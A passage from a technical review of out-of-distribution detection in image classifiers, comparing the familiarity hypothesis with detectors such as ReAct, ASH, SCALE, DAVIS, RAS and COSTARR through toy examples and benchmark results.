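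They then compared each unseen picture with the average picture of the class the network assigned to it and calculated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the logit. The table shows the result for the unseen picture with the lowest maximum logit.

| Effect of the object on the neuron | Weight for the predicted class | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Activates it | Positive | 6.23 |
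| Suppresses it | Negative | 1.11 |
| Activates it | Negative | 0.13 |
| Suppresses it | Positive | 0.05 |

In the most extreme of 857 unseen pictures, positively weighted neurons that a familiar object would have activated accounted for 83% of the drop. These neurons also explained nearly all the variation in the score across the full set. For the unseen pictures with the highest logits, their effect changed sign. Those pictures activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known picture did, so the detector missed them.

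The breakdown can only include neurons that affect the logit, so it leaves out any neuron that responds to something new but has a weight of zero, like the muzzle neuron. The experiment could still have contradicted the hypothesis if an unseen object had lowered the logit by activating neurons with negative weights, but those neurons contributed almost nothing.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also tested predictions they derived from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit should detect unseen classes better than the Mahalanobis score. The logit weights the features separately for each class, while the Mahalanobis score applies one set of weights to all classes and so includes many features irrelevant to the class in question. On five benchmarks, the maximum logit had an AUROC between 73% and 88%, compared with between 45% and 63% for the Mahalanobis score.

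All five tests used convolutional networks, and the result does not hold for every transformer. In Shin and Kim's benchmark, the maximum logit outperformed the Mahalanobis score in near-OOD detection on a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 76.5% against 55.4%. On a ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score did better, with 79.0% against 68.3%.

The second prediction was that hiding the object in a picture of a known class would make the picture look new. On the PASCAL pictures, the maximum logit separated known from unseen classes with an AUROC of only 67%. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in the known pictures, the AUROC fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

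The third was that training on additional classes would help by giving the network better features for the known ones. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unseen, then trained one network on the known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits of the ten known classes. Training on the additional classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

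That gain alone would not support the hypothesis, because richer features might also place unseen inputs further from the known classes. But the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance, reached only 58.8% on the network with additional training, and unseen pictures still activated fewer neurons strongly.

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) also supports this view. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, cropped pictures from other datasets were easier to detect than resized ones, which keep more of an object's overall structure and so more familiar features. This evidence is weaker because a subspace detector should also find it easier to flag pictures that look less like the known data.

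### Why the known classes need not be separate

If an unseen input activates every neuron half as strongly as a typical cat does, all its logits are half as large, whatever the angles between the class signatures. More generally, the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths:

z_c = w_c · h ≤ ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖

Suppose that every class's weight vector has length 1 and that the detector flags inputs whose maximum logit is below 3.5. It will then flag any input whose feature vector is shorter than 3.5, even if the classes share all their neurons and lie very close together. One class's features may also include all of another's, as long as the classifier can tell the two apart.

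A short feature vector is sufficient for a low maximum logit, but not necessary. The original dog's feature vector, (3, 0, 4), has length 5, which is longer than a typical cat's, but its maximum logit of 3 is below the threshold. The maximum logit depends on how strongly an input activates the features that count towards some known class.

This view replaces the condition on the angles with a condition on strength. Known pictures must activate their class's features more strongly than unseen pictures do, with little overlap between the two ranges of activation. Cats that are small, distant or in poor light may also have a fur activation of 3, and then no threshold on the cat logit can separate them from the dog.

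### When familiarity misleads

A detector that relies on weaker activation of familiar features can miss a new object beside a familiar one. If a classifier was trained on cats but not dogs, the cat in a picture of both produces all the expected cat features, so the maximum logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. This only works if the object finder also detects objects from classes that weren't in its training data.

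*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) raises a related problem. When an input is abnormal because of something added, a detector that relies on familiar features will consistently miss it if the network does not represent the addition well. The paper proposes counting whatever the familiar features leave unexplained as evidence of novelty. A more basic objection, discussed in the next section, is that a classifier may discard the information this method needs.

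An attacker can also alter an image to mislead the detector. The maximum logit is a smooth function of the pixel values almost everywhere, so an attacker with access to the network can compute how each pixel affects it. Many tiny changes can then add up to a large change in the score while the picture looks the same to a person. The attacker can raise the score to hide an unseen object or lower it to make a known object look new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines such attacks on familiarity scores, including the maximum softmax probability. Other detectors can be vulnerable too, but familiarity scores are an especially direct target because an attacker only has to increase the evidence for one of the known classes.

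### Is the activation weaker overall?

Results from larger networks do not support the simple version of the hypothesis, in which unseen inputs produce weaker activations in general, although the evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests it.

In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) sorted each image's activations from strongest to weakest and averaged them over each dataset. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the strongest activations were weaker for unseen inputs than for known ones, as expected. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they were stronger for all five OOD sets than for known inputs. The ImageNet network's energy scores were still lower for unseen inputs, averaging 12.3 against 17.2 for known ones.

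Feature norms are equally inconsistent. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, note that some researchers found shorter feature vectors for unseen classes and others found longer ones, and that norms also differ between known classes. They compared the maximum logit with PostMax, a detector that divides the maximum logit by the feature norm. Across five ImageNet networks and four sets of unseen inputs, PostMax did better in 19 of 20 comparisons, on a measure that combines rejecting unseen inputs with labelling known ones correctly. If unseen inputs had shorter feature vectors, dividing by the norm would make them look more familiar and detection would get worse.

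A narrower version of this view could still be true given these results, in which unseen inputs activate the features of their predicted class weakly compared with other features. Guglielmo and Masana's detector, RAS, is a good test because it removes every difference in overall strength. RAS sorts the activations of each known picture and averages them at each rank, which it does only once. It then gives the strongest neuron of each new picture the highest average, the second strongest the next highest, and so on.

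Suppose the average sorted activations are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the cat logit is the sum of neurons 1 and 2. A cat input with activations (6, 4, 1, 0) becomes (5, 3, 2, 1), with a logit of 8. An unseen input with activations (2, 1, 4, 0) becomes (3, 2, 5, 1), with a logit of 5. The two modified vectors contain the same four numbers, so they have the same norm. The unseen input still scores lower because its strongest activation is in a neuron that the cat logit does not include.

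RAS raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 84.0% to 86.6% on the ImageNet ResNet-50, and from 90.0% to 90.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. It should have ruined detection if overall strength were essential. Guglielmo and Masana also tried versions of RAS that only weaken or only strengthen activations, and both helped in most settings. They attribute the gain mainly to less variation in the scores within each dataset.

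### Comparing activation patterns

The maximum logit reduces a feature vector to one number per class. Several detectors instead compare the whole pattern of activations with the patterns that known classes produce, so they can also detect unusually strong activations.

OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, is an early example. It was partly a response to "fooling images", artificial pictures that a network labels with high confidence although they look like nothing in particular. A threshold on the softmax probability did not stop these. As Rabinowitz and colleagues describe it, OpenMax uses the distance between an input's activations and the average activations of a class:

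1. Average the penultimate-layer activations of each known class.
2. Measure how far training pictures lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution (a curve suited to extreme values) to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use this curve to estimate the probability that its distance is too large for the predicted class. The full method does this for several of the top-ranked classes.
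4. Move that share of the class's score to an additional "unknown" class, and apply the softmax.

If the dog scores 3 for cat and 0 for truck, and the curve gives a 0.8 probability that it is too far from the cats, OpenMax reduces the cat score to 0.6 and gives "unknown" a score of 2.4. The softmax then assigns "unknown" a probability of 80%.

OpenMax doesn't require the class averages to be orthogonal, because it only checks the distance to each one. Rabinowitz and colleagues judge that it did not do much better in practice than a good ordinary classifier with a threshold.

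A runtime monitor, which checks a network while it is in use, can work with even less information. One type records only which neurons are active. During setup, it stores the on/off patterns of correctly labelled training pictures for each class. When the network labels a new input "cat", the monitor compares the input's pattern with the stored cat patterns and raises an alarm if none is close enough in Hamming distance, the number of neurons in which two patterns differ.

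Take a layer of six neurons with two stored cat patterns, 111000 and 110100, and a monitor that allows a Hamming distance of 1.

| Input labelled "cat" | Pattern | Distance to 111000 | Distance to 110100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new cat | 110000 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| An unseen dog with two new features | 110011 | 3 | 3 | Flag |
| An unseen fox with one new feature | 111001 | 1 | 3 | Accept |

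With an allowance of 0, the monitor would have rejected the new cat, because its exact pattern was not in the training data. With a larger allowance, the monitor soon accepts too many patterns. It accepts 2 of the 64 possible patterns of six neurons with an allowance of 0, 12 with an allowance of 1 and 32 with an allowance of 2.

The monitor can detect additional features even when their weights are zero, unlike the maximum logit, but it discards activation strength. In the version of the example with no muzzle neuron, the dog would have the same pattern as a cat because its fur neuron is on, even though its activation is only 3. The monitor therefore relies on differences between sets of active neurons, much as SHELS does, but it compares the input only with its predicted class and does not need the known classes to have exclusive sets.

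Neuron activation coverage keeps the strength of each activation and records how common each level is for each neuron in the training data. A simple version scores a new input by averaging min(n_j / r, 1) over all neurons, where n_j is the number of training pictures with about the same activation in neuron j as the new input, and r is the number needed for that level of activation to count as fully covered.

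Suppose r is 50, and 40 training pictures have a fur activation near 3, hundreds have a wheel activation near 0, and none has a muzzle activation near 4. The dog at (3, 0, 4) gets (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.6, and a typical cat gets 1. The score falls when a familiar feature is unusually weak or when another is unusually strong.

This simple version treats the neurons separately, so it misses new combinations. An input at (4, 4, 0) would get a full score, because many cats have a fur activation of 4 and many trucks have a wheel activation of 4, although no training picture has both. The full method also accounts for how strongly each neuron affects the network's output, and that effect depends on the other neurons.

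### Clipping, pruning and scaling

Another group of detectors edits the activations before computing a familiarity score, usually the energy score. Four of them are widely used:

- ReAct caps every activation at a fixed value, which it takes from the training data.
- ASH sets all but the strongest activations of each input to zero. The version called ASH-P stops there, and ASH-S also multiplies the remaining activations by a factor.
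- SCALE multiplies all activations by the same factor as ASH-S and removes none.
- DICE edits the weights instead. For each class, it keeps only those that usually contribute most to the logit.

The factor in ASH-S and SCALE is e^r, where r = Q/Q_p, Q is the sum of all activations, and Q_p is the sum of those above a chosen percentile. The factor is larger when activation is spread over many neurons than when it is concentrated in a few.

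ReAct came from the observation that OOD inputs often produce abnormally high activations in a few neurons, whereas the Familiarity Hypothesis would suggest weaker ones. These high activations can explain why a familiarity score fails, because one very strong activation can raise a logit as much as several ordinary ones.

Suppose a class gives all four neurons a weight of 1. A known input has activations (5, 3, 2, 2), and an unseen one has (9, 2, 1, 0). The table shows the logit after each edit, with a cap of 5 for ReAct and the 50th percentile for the others.

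| Edit | Known input | Unseen input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| ReAct | 12 | 8 |
| ASH-P | 8 | 11 |
| ASH-S | 35.9 | 32.7 |
| SCALE | 53.8 | 35.7 |

Capping and scaling separate the two inputs, but pruning alone makes the unseen one look more familiar. ASH-S works here despite its pruning. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), which introduced SCALE, reached the same conclusion through a mathematical analysis that assumes activations follow a bell curve with negative values set to zero, and that known inputs have a higher average activation than unseen ones.

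Under that analysis, scaling is better than pruning only if the average activation, divided by its standard deviation, is higher for known than for unseen inputs. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition did not hold in three of the four main OpenOOD setups, where pruning was better for a wide range of percentiles.

Their benchmark results are correspondingly mixed. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the energy score alone had an average AUROC of 84.0%. ReAct raised this to 87.2%, ASH-S to 89.7% and SCALE to 90.4%, while DICE left it almost unchanged at 83.8%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the energy score alone had an average AUROC of 90.0%, and all four edits lowered it: ReAct to 89.3%, SCALE to 85.2%, ASH-S to 82.9% and DICE to 82.3%. These results use the best settings for each method, which Guglielmo and Masana chose using OOD examples.

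The sorted activations suggest why. In the ImageNet network, unseen inputs have higher peaks than known ones, as in the table. In the CIFAR-10 network, they have lower peaks and more activity among the weaker neurons, so their activation is more evenly spread and the factor e^r tends to amplify them more. ASH-S and SCALE do harm in the CIFAR-10 network, where unseen inputs are weaker in the way Dietterich and Guyer described.

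Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier added ReAct and ASH-S to nine existing scores on two convolutional networks, editing an earlier layer than usual. With one exception, ASH-S made almost no difference on average. ReAct increased the average error of all nine scores, although it helped several of them on CIFAR-100.

DICE is the closest of these methods to the Familiarity Hypothesis because it keeps only the features that a known class normally activates. When Dietterich and Guyer tested it on unseen classes from the same dataset, it did about as well as the maximum logit on ImageNet and slightly worse on the smaller datasets.

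### Activation maps before averaging

All these detectors start from a feature vector that has lost some information. In most convolutional networks, each entry of the vector is the average of a grid of activations called an activation map. The map shows how strongly a feature is present in each part of the picture. A cat's face that fills a quarter of the picture might produce the map (8, 0, 0, 0), and a faint texture over the whole picture might produce (2, 2, 2, 2). Both maps have an average of 2, so they give the same entry in the vector.

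Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, restore part of what averaging removes. One version of their method replaces the average with the maximum of the map. The other adds the standard deviation σ_j, which measures the spread, to the average m_j:

h_j = m_j + γσ_j

With γ = 0.5, the cat's face gets 2 + 0.5 × 3.46 = 3.73 and the texture still gets 2. The modified vector can then go into almost any existing detector. Hassan and colleagues chose γ using known pictures with added noise in place of OOD examples.

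In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between known pictures and textures was consistently larger for maximum activation than for average activation. This supports the familiarity view and suggests that averaging hides some of the difference. Unseen pictures may contain traces of a familiar feature throughout but have no place where it is strong.

The benefit depended on the network and the detector. The table shows FPR95 for ImageNet networks, averaged over five far-OOD sets, with the version that adds the spread.

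| Network and detector | Without DAVIS | With DAVIS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SCALE | 24.8% | 22.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, nearest neighbours | 67.2% | 39.4% |
| Swin-B, nearest neighbours | 69.1% | 37.2% |

The large gains came with a detector that measures the distance to training features, so they do not show that unseen inputs merely activate familiar features less. The maximum was also much less useful than the spread on these two newer networks, and it raised the FPR95 to 80.7% on ConvNeXt-B.

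On near-OOD sets, adding the spread raised the average AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection from 77.2% to 82.2% on Swin-B and from 75.4% to 77.2% on ConvNeXt-B. DAVIS cannot be used in the same way on a standard ViT, which has no final averaging step.

### Why ASH fails on transformers

Shin and Kim tested ReAct, ASH and DICE on three ImageNet networks. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
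|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| DICE | 73.1% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 53.2% | 46.5% |

On the ResNet-50, ASH did better than the other 17 detectors tested, but on the two transformers it performed close to chance. The unseen classes were the same in each case, so their resemblance to the known ones cannot explain the difference. On far-OOD inputs, ASH's AUROC also fell, from 95.7% on the ResNet-50 to 51.6% on the ViT and 44.6% on the Swin transformer.

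The main explanation is that ASH assumes activations are never negative. The last hidden layer of a ResNet ends with a ReLU, so a value near zero means that a feature is absent, and removing it has little effect. Yang and colleagues add that ReLU activations are sparse (many are zero). Transformers instead apply layer normalisation, which centres the activations around zero. A strongly negative activation can then be as informative as a strongly positive one, but ASH ranks it lowest and removes it.

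Suppose a class has the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), so its members have positive activations in the first two neurons and negative ones in the last two. A known input at (5, 3, −3, −4) has a logit of 15, and an unseen one at (5, 3, 1, 2) has a logit of 5. If ASH-P keeps the top half of the activations, both inputs become (5, 3, 0, 0), with a logit of 8, so the logit no longer separates them.

The scaling factor makes the problem worse. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that positive and negative activations cancel in the sum Q. For the known input, Q is 1 and Q_p is 8, so the factor is e^0.125, or 1.13. For the unseen input, Q is 11 and the factor is 3.96. ASH-S therefore produces logits of 9.1 for the known input and 31.6 for the unseen one, which reverses their order.

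The same reversal occurs in real networks. Kim and colleagues tested ASH-S on ten ImageNet networks. Its average AUROC was between 85% and 90% on the three whose activations are never negative, but between 20% and 52% on the seven with negative activations. On five of those seven it was below 27%, which means ASH-S usually scored an unseen input as more familiar than a known one. Shin and Kim's results are nearer to 50% probably because they used a different version, ASH-B, which gives every activation it keeps the same value. Their overall AUROCs of 88.7% on the ResNet-50 and 52.2% on the ViT almost match the 88.8% and 52.6% that Guglielmo and Masana report for ASH-B.

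ReAct is less affected because it changes only the highest activations and leaves the negative ones alone. Hassan and colleagues suggest another reason why detectors in general do worse on newer networks. Many of these networks use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU, and these activation functions seem to produce more overlap between the features of known and unseen inputs.

However, results can differ widely even on the same type of network. Hassan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.0% for ASH-S on a ConvNeXt-B, while Kim and colleagues report 26.6%. Their OOD sets differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 59 points. They probably also used different trained weights or applied ASH at different points in the network.

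Kim and colleagues repair the scaling factor by computing it from absolute values. In the example, the known input then has a factor of e^(15/9), or 5.29, and a scaled logit of 79.4, while the unseen one has 19.8. They also reduce the factor according to how much of the evidence points the wrong way. If C_p is the sum of the positive terms in the largest logit and C_n is the total size of the negative terms, the penalty is proportional to

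A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

For the known input, all four terms are positive and A is 0. For the unseen input, C_p is 8 and C_n is 3, so A is 0.27. Unseen inputs tended to have a higher A in all the networks that Kim and colleagues plotted. This extends familiarity to negative activations, because a known class can be recognisable by what it suppresses as well as by what it activates.

On the ViT-B/16, absolute values raised SCALE's average AUROC from 68.3% to 81.6%, and the penalty raised it to 82.9%. The maximum softmax probability, which requires no editing of activations, reached 80.6%. On the ResNet-50, the repaired method reached 90.7% and the softmax probability 81.2%, so editing activations remains far more useful on the kind of network it was designed for. On the ViT, the distance-based Mahalanobis score performed better than the scores based on familiarity, with an average AUROC of 87.2%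 over the same five OOD sets in Shin and Kim's tests.

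## The view that a classifier's features may lack the needed information

All the detectors described so far need known and unseen inputs to have different feature vectors. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not ensure this, because the classification loss only rewards features that help tell the known classes apart. If the toy network had no muzzle neuron, no score computed from its features or logits could separate a furry enough dog from a cat.

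Li and colleagues claim that the features of known and unseen inputs can be indistinguishable, as in this example. They also claim that even when the features differ, a detector built only from known classes lacks the information to identify which directions in feature space hold the useful difference. Fixing the first problem requires another network or another layer, while fixing the second requires information about the unseen classes.

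### Indistinguishable features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of the test pictures correctly. When they then gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' in a plot of the two directions with the most variation. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

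The features may still have contained information about dogs. The plot shows only two directions, and the Mahalanobis score may have used the others badly.

In a second, more direct experiment, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the feature vectors of ID and OOD pictures. They tested it on held-out pictures, using four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and three OOD sets (Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD). ImageNet-OOD contains pictures from ImageNet-21K categories that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD pictures.

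The oracle is linear, so its remaining error, 1 − AUROC, approximates the lowest error a linear score can reach. Li and colleagues treat it as a limit for every detector that uses these features, but a nonlinear score can sometimes do better. Suppose known inputs have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and unseen inputs have (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Every linear score then has an AUROC of 50%, yet the product of the two entries is 1 for every known input and −1 for every unseen one. The limit also applies only to features from the last hidden layer.

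The oracle can also overestimate how much information the features contain about new classes. Textures and iNaturalist come from different sources than ImageNet, so a linear classifier may separate them from ImageNet partly by photographic style rather than by class.

### Useful directions that a detector cannot identify

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a mathematical reason why useful directions are hard to find. Suppose the known and unseen inputs form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape in feature space. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score then depends on the distance between their centres, relative to their spread, but not on the direction from one centre to the other. Fitting a detector only to the known cloud gives no basis for favouring one direction over another.

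Suppose an unseen class differs from the known data by three standard deviations in one direction of a 768-dimensional feature space, and not at all in the others. A score that uses only that direction has a calculated AUROC of 98%. The Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations in all 768 directions, and random variation in the other 767 hides most of the difference, so its AUROC is about 56%. Narrowing the space to 32 directions that include the useful one would raise the AUROC to about 76%.

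Li and colleagues tried such narrowing on real networks. They computed principal components, the directions of greatest variation, from ID and OOD features together, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the two ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. Some of the gain comes from choosing the best of four results on the test data, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

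The chosen directions did not carry over to other unseen classes. On a ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data alone. With the ViTs, they performed little or no better on ImageNet-OOD than the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

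A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why a direction that helps with one unseen class can hurt with another. Known values are normally distributed around 0 and unseen values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the known data perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A detector that flags only high values reaches 92%. If the unseen values were centred on −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would fall to 8%, while the first's would stay at 86%.

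Balachandran found the same gap between what features contain and what detectors can use. In 19 tests on pictures, text and scanned documents, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 87% and 100%. Detectors fitted only to ID data usually did worse. The gap was negligible when a CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, between 2 and 10 points for most unseen classes close to the known ones, and 29 points in the hardest case. Most of these tests used 77 measurements of how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary feature vectors.

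One of Balachandran's other tests used ordinary features, taken from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unseen data. The linear classifier reached 95.3%, but the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors reached only 63.5%. The features contained most of the information needed to separate the two datasets, but the detectors could not use it. This result supports the claim about unknown directions much more than the claim about indistinguishable features.

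The Mahalanobis score may also weight the directions badly. It emphasizes directions in which known inputs vary little, which helped with the toy dog. But in the four cases Balachandran measured, 86% to 94% of the difference between known and unseen inputs lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance. Li and colleagues found a related effect on ImageNet features from a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions equally, the model fit the known data less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

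### Uncertain labels are not unseen classes

According to Li and colleagues, scores based on logits have another weakness. A low maximum softmax probability means that the network does not strongly favor any one known label, which is not the same as evidence that none of them fits.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, and networks tend to be less confident about them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known data, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

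Classifiers can also give confident labels to pictures of unseen classes. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The confidence of ImageNet networks barely separated the "striped" category of Textures from known pictures. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

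Another approach measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about a network's weights that comes from limited training data. An ensemble of separately trained networks can estimate it by how much the networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training data for the known classes grows, even though the unseen classes still exist. They tested a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that tracked uncertainty in its last layer, and its OOD detection got worse as they added training data.

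Combining features with logits did not reliably solve these problems either. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability helped on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Outliers, larger networks and broader training

Training a classifier with an additional "unseen" class does not necessarily solve this problem, because the examples of that class may not represent everything outside the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. When tested on the other CIFAR-100 classes, the network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

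Outlier exposure has the same limitation. In one test with a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection of most sets of unseen classes but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the natural images used as outliers.

Larger networks trained on more data do better because they learn more varied features. With the maximum logit as the detection score, a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 45% for the largest network tested, a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2. DINOv2 is a method for learning features from a large image collection without labels. Performance improved slowly with size, and even with the ViT-G/14, the linear oracle's error was over 5% and the best of six ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle.

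Training data also affected OOD detection. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks of nine types with six kinds of pretraining. Among the less accurate networks, detection improved roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, networks with similar accuracy differed more in detection. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, probably because those images come from the same collection.

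This fits the argument that a network needs a reason to learn the relevant features. It also suggests that the reason can come from other training data and need not involve labelling the unseen classes as outliers. Two further comparisons support this:

- In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2 features did far better than those of other broadly trained networks with a nearest-neighbour detector, without any training on the known classes. Further training on the known data did not always help when there were many varied classes.
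- *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that two networks trained on ImageNet-21K sometimes matched or beat versions fine-tuned on ImageNet when the detector was the relative Mahalanobis score.

Broad training helps only if it includes images similar to those in the task. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a large dataset of industrial images, and one of its tasks involves almonds. Three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse on that task than specialised ones, probably because CLIP's training data contained few similar images.

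### Earlier layers

A network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer can lose information about the input but cannot add any. If the last hidden layer does not distinguish dogs from cats, an earlier one still might.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for this information with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Their detector, SAID, works as follows:

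1. Train one SAE on each of several layers, using only known-class pictures.
2. For each known class, average the SAE entries over its training pictures.
3. For a new picture, compute the cosine between its SAE entries and the average for its predicted class, separately at each layer.
4. Average these cosines, and flag the picture if the result is low.

With a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% over eight OOD sets, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. Most of the gain came from sets that differ visibly from ImageNet. On Textures, for example, SAID reached 95.3% and the best other detector reached 92.5%. On the two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, SAID only matched the best alternative. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 64.3%, well below the 72.5% achieved with the maximum logit.

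Results for individual layers explain the pattern. SAID detected Textures better in earlier layers but NINCO best in the last one. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly found that late layers of a ResNet-18 were usually best for detecting new classes, while early layers were useful for detecting changes in image quality or style. Early layers respond to edges and simple patterns, which may reveal an unusual texture more readily than an unfamiliar animal.

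In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested single layers in networks trained in several ways and found that an earlier layer rarely did better than the last. Averaging scores from several layers helped CLIP but made little difference to ViTs trained as ordinary classifiers. They applied each network's existing final head to the earlier layers, although it was trained only on the last layer's output. An earlier layer may therefore have done poorly because the head didn't suit it rather than because it lacked information.

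For CLIP, the combination of layers was chosen using only images of known classes. With a ViT-B/16, this combination reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 42% to 31%. FPR95 fell from 57% to 26% on Textures but rose from 37% to 46% on the scene photographs of SUN. Adding layers gives a detector more information, but the choice of which information to use still has to be made without knowing the unseen classes.

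### Features that small weights suppress

Information can also be present in the last hidden layer but have no effect on the logits. Rabinowitz and colleagues call their version of this idea the attenuation hypothesis. A classifier gives many features a weight near zero for a particular class because it uses those features to recognise other classes. These small weights help it label known inputs, but they also suppress signs that an input belongs to none of the known classes.

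The muzzle neuron in the toy network is an extreme case because its weight is zero for both classes. In the ImageNet networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues examined, every feature had a substantial weight for at least one class and a near-zero weight for others. An unseen input labelled "cat" might therefore activate features the network learned for quite different classes.

Their detector, COSTARR, compares the features both before and after the weights suppress them. For the predicted class m, it multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight, without adding up the products:

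H_m = h ⊙ w_m

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. COSTARR joins h and H_m into one long vector, C_m, and compares it with the average such vector for class m, written M_m. The score is

S = λ · ½ [1 + cos(C_m, M_m)]

where λ is the maximum logit, rescaled so that the range of logits on correctly labelled training pictures runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the toy network's training logits range from 0 to 4. The average joined vector for cats is (4, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0), and the dog's is (3, 0, 4, 3, 0, 0). Their cosine is 0.73 and λ is 0.75, so the dog scores 0.65.

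| Input | Feature vector | Maximum logit | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Dog | (3, 0, 4) | 3 | 0.65 |
| Furrier dog | (4, 0, 4) | 4 | 0.91 |
| Furrier dog, if no neuron responds to the muzzle | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 |

COSTARR gives the furrier dog a lower score than the cat, although their logits are equal. It cannot do this in the last row, where the information is missing rather than suppressed, because it can only use features that the network has learned.

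Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large transformer. They compared 40 known pictures of the class with the NINCO pictures that the network had most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known pictures and 8.14 for the NINCO pictures, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

They then tested five ImageNet networks. The table shows the AUROC on NINCO for detectors including PostMax, which divides the maximum logit by the feature norm.

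| Network | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 76.5% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 82.0% | 83.1% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| ViT-H | 78.6% | 82.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Hiera-H | 78.6% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 90.7% |

COSTARR did best on every network, and it needs no OOD data to set its formula. Its lead of 5 to 12 points over the maximum logit suggests that the logits leave out useful information.

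The ResNet-50 comparison may overstate how well COSTARR ranks against other detectors. In that comparison, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 80.4% on iNaturalist, but Karmacharya and colleagues report 91.2% for the same type of network, probably with different trained weights. In their tests, the relative Mahalanobis score reached 81.9% on NINCO, about the same as COSTARR in the ResNet-50 comparison.

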